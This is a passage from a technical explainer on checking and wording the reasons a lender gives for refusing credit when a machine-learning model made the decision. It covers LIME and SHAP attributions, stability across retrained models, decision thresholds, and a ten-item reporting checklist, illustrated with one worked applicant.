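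For the retraining check, Caraker and colleagues suggest a quick screen with five models, then an average over at least 25 for any pair of features that looks unstable. Because a new seed alone may not change boosted trees, the lender trains each model on a different random selection of past applicants. It should also test this applicant's own scores instead of relying on a stable ranking for the whole model. Caraker and colleagues show that individual rankings are on average at least as unstable as the overall one, if the model's randomness is independent of the differences between people.

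Across the 25 models, late payments lead card use by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives 0.83, well below the 1.96 needed to call one of them ahead. To cut reversals to 5%, the lender would need

$$M=\frac{2.71\times 1.8^2}{0.3^2}\approx 98\ \text{models}$$

If a different pair of features had ranked highest in most of the retrained models, the lender could still have given these two reasons for this refusal, but it should have warned the applicant that the reasons might change with its next model.

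### Querying the model about the leading reasons

The last check runs the model directly, without the surrogate. The lender replaces one value in the applicant's record with the corresponding value from each of the 50 people who narrowly passed, and runs the model each time. Repeating this for five features takes 250 predictions. Changing late payments alone lowers her average risk to 35.0%, and changing card use alone lowers it to 34.2%. Both features clearly matter, but card use ranks first in this test because the model penalises it more heavily when the loan is large, as hers is.

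Next, the lender replaces both leading features together, using the values of each of the 50 people in turn. Her average risk falls to 28.2%, and the model would approve her in 41 of the 50 cases. When the lender replaces the other three features instead, her average risk is still 39.8%, and the model would refuse her every time.

If changing a leading feature had made no difference, the surrogate might have been wrong, or two of the applicant's problems might have shared a single penalty, like the late payments and debt in the earlier examples. The lender can find out which by changing features in pairs. It should name both features if changing a pair has an effect, and drop the reason if no pair does.

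### What the letter can say

The lender decides to give two reasons without an order:

> Your late payments and how much of your card limits you use raised your predicted risk the most, compared with applicants we only just approved. We have not ranked these two factors. Improving only one of them would probably not have changed our decision.

The letter leaves out loan size and credit history. Each accounts for about a tenth of the gap, and the model would still have refused her if both had matched those of people who passed. The lender couldn't have left them out just because their scores were noisy, since US law doesn't let it omit a principal reason. It also can't avoid the duty to give reasons by declining to rank them. Where the law requires an order, as it does for some credit scores, the lender needs to choose a rule for near-ties in advance.

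The last sentence of the letter came from querying the model, because the scores alone couldn't support it. None of the user studies described earlier tested a letter like this, so the lender should check what people conclude from it before sending thousands.

Other ways of showing an uncertain ranking suit other readers and other results:

- **A range of ranks.** Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, calculate ranges that contain all the true ranks with high probability. Late payments and card use might each be "first or second". Their method is for scores that describe a whole model, and Goldwasser and Hooker found that it usually confirms fewer ranks than theirs. An auditor could use such ranges more easily than an applicant.
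- **Only the orderings that every good model supports.** This is the approach of *Partial Order in Chaos*. It is cautious, but each added model can only remove orderings. In the example, the two models that put loan size above card use would be enough to remove that ordering.
- **One entry for close substitutes.** For features such as salary and bonus, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the group's total and saying that its members are interchangeable. That wouldn't suit late payments and card use, which are tied in size but are separate problems.

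Naming the comparison group also helps, although it doesn't make the rest of a letter reliable. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives an example of a language model's explanation of a refused loan. It tells the applicant that her repayment period is 48 months, compared with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants, which is clear and easy to check. It also calls the period "the single strongest driver of the denial" and suggests asking for a smaller loan. The text scored 100% for matching the values, signs and ranks of the SHAP explanation, but that score can't show whether the period would still rank first against another comparison group, or whether a smaller loan would have been approved.

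### Setting the thresholds

No source gives a threshold that suits every use, and Burger says his own checks don't supply one because the acceptable error depends on the use and its consequences. Thackshanaramana proposes cut-offs for the average rank correlation between the explanations of equally good models. A lender could report the explanation with confidence if the correlation is above 0.7. If it is below 0.5, the lender should treat no single explanation as definitive and could send the case to a person for review. In tests on models left out of the calculation, the explanation agreed with a new model 89.2% of the time when the correlation was above 0.7 and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5.

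Thackshanaramana calls this a heuristic fitted to the study's own data. Even above 0.7, about one new model in nine disagreed. Unless a human reviewer can query the model that made the decision, they have no better way than the lender to find the right reason.

A lender can set its own threshold from the harm that each kind of mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that a reason is wrong, *W* the harm of giving a wrong reason and *O* the harm of omitting a right one. Giving the reason has an expected harm of *pW*, and omitting it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*O*. The lender should therefore give the reason only if

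$$p<\frac{O}{O+W}$$

If showing a wrong reason does four times as much harm as omitting a correct one, a reason should be shown only when its chance of being wrong is below 20%, and if it does 19 times as much harm, below 5%. The ratio should be higher for a mortgage than for a small increase in a card limit, because someone refused a mortgage may spend a year fixing the wrong problem. Omitting a correct reason also does harm, because an applicant is unlikely to look for a reporting error behind a reason she never sees.

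The probability *p* covers every way a reason can be wrong. A rank test with a 5% error rate limits only errors from sampling noise, so passing it doesn't ensure that *p* is below 5%. The acceptable rate also depends on how many people are affected. A lender that sends 100,000 letters a year and accepts a 5% risk in each should expect up to 5,000 of them to contain a wrong reason.

The natural comparison for the surrogate's error is the smallest difference the letter relies on, which here is the 4.9 points between card use and loan size. An error of 0.6 points is small compared with that gap, but nine points would have been far too large. Even 0.6 points would have been too much if the letter had ranked the two leading reasons.

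### The 2026 reporting checklist

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also proposes ten things that anyone who publishes attributions should report. The second column shows what the lender might report for this applicant.

| Item | Entry for this applicant |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Boosted trees; probability of default |
| Features and grouping | Five, with the three card columns as one |
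| Comparison group | 50 people just under the 30% cutoff |
| What replaces a feature | The value of one of those people |
| Sampling design | A coin toss for each feature; LIME's default kernel |
| Guarantees | Ignored features score zero apart from noise; no sum property |
| Samples and uncertainty | 20 runs of 1,000; standard deviation 0.2; seeds saved |
| Sanity check | All scores below 0.5 points on a model trained with shuffled outcomes |
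| Faithfulness and stability | Error of 0.6 points for her record; same top two in every run |
| Known problems | Card use and loan size interact; some combinations may be rare |

The sanity check tests whether the explanation depends on what the model has learned. If a model trained on shuffled outcomes had produced much the same scores, the lender would have had to discard the explanation.

The survey presents the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Its example, a SHAP explanation of a credit model, fits in one paragraph, so most of the work is in running the checks. A complete list would let an auditor reproduce the ranking and see which choices produced it. But a lender could fill in all ten items and still send a misleading letter, because the list sets no thresholds for passing and doesn't cover whether the reasons survive retraining or whether the person affected understands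 them.

### If the checks fail

A model that is interpretable by design needs no surrogate, so it avoids the surrogate's errors. The lender can read each feature's contribution directly from the formula, but that contribution may still give little information about the individual. Sudjianto and Burakov explain that a conventional scorecard gives 85% card use the same value whether the applicant has a fifteen-year file with no late payments or a two-year file with recent ones. Simple models also have trouble with correlated features. Lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to zero, can keep one of two near-duplicates and drop the other, and Caraker and colleagues show that the choice can be arbitrary.

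Changing the model can change the reasons too. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom both of Thackshanaramana's models rated high-risk, the leading factor was prior convictions in the boosted trees and age in the logistic regression. A simpler model's reasons would be accurate only for its own decisions, so a lender that switched to one couldn't use it to explain the old model's refusals.

**A counterfactual statement** tells the applicant what would have led to approval. For this applicant, it might be "You would have been approved with no late payments in the past two years and card use below 30%." The lender can confirm this by querying the model once. But many different changes could reverse the same decision, so the lender has to choose which to mention. People also tend to take the features in a counterfactual as the main reasons for the refusal. Thackshanaramana notes that the changes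 a person needs to make depend on the model, so the statement may no longer be true when the applicant reapplies.

**Reasons found by querying the model directly** avoid the gap between a feature's score and the effect of changing that feature. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) ranks each feature by the probability that the person could get approved by changing it alone. In the paper's lending experiments, the usual lists from LIME and SHAP could give people "reasons without recourse", meaning features that wouldn't get them approved even if changed. The method also identifies people who couldn't get approved by changing any single feature.

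This applicant has almost no responsive features, meaning features she could change on their own to get approved. The model would still refuse her with the late-payment record of any of the 50 people, and would approve her with the card use of only one of them. A letter that listed only responsive features would therefore tell her almost nothing, although the two main reasons are clear once the lender changes them together. Testing pairs solves that problem, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five features to 190 with twenty. A responsive feature also isn't necessarily a principal reason, and the lender has to name the feature that did most to cause a refusal even if the person can't change it.

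With only a few features, the lender can skip the surrogate and calculate the Shapley values exactly. Five features give 32 ways to mix the applicant's values with another person's, so comparing the applicant with 50 people takes 1,600 predictions, fewer than two of the LIME runs above require. Sudjianto and Burakov did this with six groups of features, which takes 64 predictions for each comparison. Twenty separate features would take more than a million for each comparison, so a lender with a larger model would first have to group its columns into a few reasons that customers recognise.

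Exact calculation removes the sampling noise and the surrogate's error, but the lender still has to justify the comparison group and decide how to divide joint effects. For this applicant, exact calculation gives 6.5 points for late payments and 6.3 for card use, while changing one feature at a time still puts card use first. She would therefore get the same letter, which lists both reasons without ranking them.
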